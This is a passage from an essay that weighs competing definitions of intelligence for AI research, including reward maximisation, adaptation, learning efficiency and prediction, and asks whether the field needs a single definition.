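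| Maximising reward | Very simple | Favours greed; human and machine rewards are hard to compare |
| Adapting to an environment | Simple, with wide support from experts | Too broad; concentrates on the present |
| Learning efficiently | Gives credit for good methods instead of large amounts of data | Ranks children above adults; assumes unlimited data and computing power |
| Predicting accurately | Simple and easy to test | Doesn't explain action; includes weather forecasting |

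Several of these verdicts are open to dispute. Chen says Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, so a system that needs more data scores lower. The formula does ignore computing time, which is a separate objection.

The objections to defining intelligence as adaptation don't fit Wang's version well. Chen's examples of creatures that adapt with little intelligence are bacteria, tardigrades and migrating birds. Wang counts only changes that a single system makes in response to its own experience, which excludes evolved traits such as instinctive migration and a tardigrade's toughness. His definition also isn't focused on the present, since he describes adaptation as using past experience to predict future situations. Chen himself cites a survey in which 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed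 with any of the other eight.

Chen's case against defining intelligence by reward relies on an experiment in which children could eat a marshmallow immediately or wait and get more. He argues that a reward-based definition would count the child who eats immediately as more intelligent. But reinforcement learning maximises total reward, so the child who waits does better. Chen replies that we can't tell from a good total whether the child planned ahead or was just lucky. That is a fair point about one trial, but luck matters much less if we test the child in many situations.

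Chen is generous in rating his own definition highly for exactness. His reason is that it captures many aspects of human prediction, but that is a reason to call it similar to the everyday concept. He gives no formula for benefit and no rule for weighing it against accuracy, so his definition has the same gap as the experiential one. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, makes a similar complaint about Wang's one-sentence definition, which takes two and a half pages to explain.

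### Whether one definition is enough

Stone prefers a "big tent", in which researchers use different working definitions, to a single definition for the whole field, because each definition draws attention to different features of intelligence and the useful definitions will change as knowledge grows. He thinks policymakers don't need a single definition either, because they should regulate particular uses of AI sector by sector. Wang accepts that no definition is uniquely correct, but he wants each project to choose one main aim, because progress towards one kind of AI may not be progress towards another. These views are compatible, because a field can include many aims even if each project has only one.

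In a talk that Vastola describes, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein went further, arguing that we can see AI improving without defining intelligence precisely, just as the Wright brothers improved their aeroplanes without defining flight. Vastola agrees that AI is improving but thinks that even a rough definition helps researchers find questions they can answer. The analogy also depends on having obvious things to measure. The Wrights could measure how long and how far a plane flew, and a plane that improved on both was clearly better. If one AI system plays better chess and another learns new games faster, we can't say which is more intelligent until we decide how much each ability matters.

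Carnap faced a similar problem with "probability". As Chen explains, he concluded that people were using the word for two concepts, how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may also refer to two concepts, what an agent can do now and how efficiently it learns. The fixed chess program would then have some intelligence in the first sense and none in the second.
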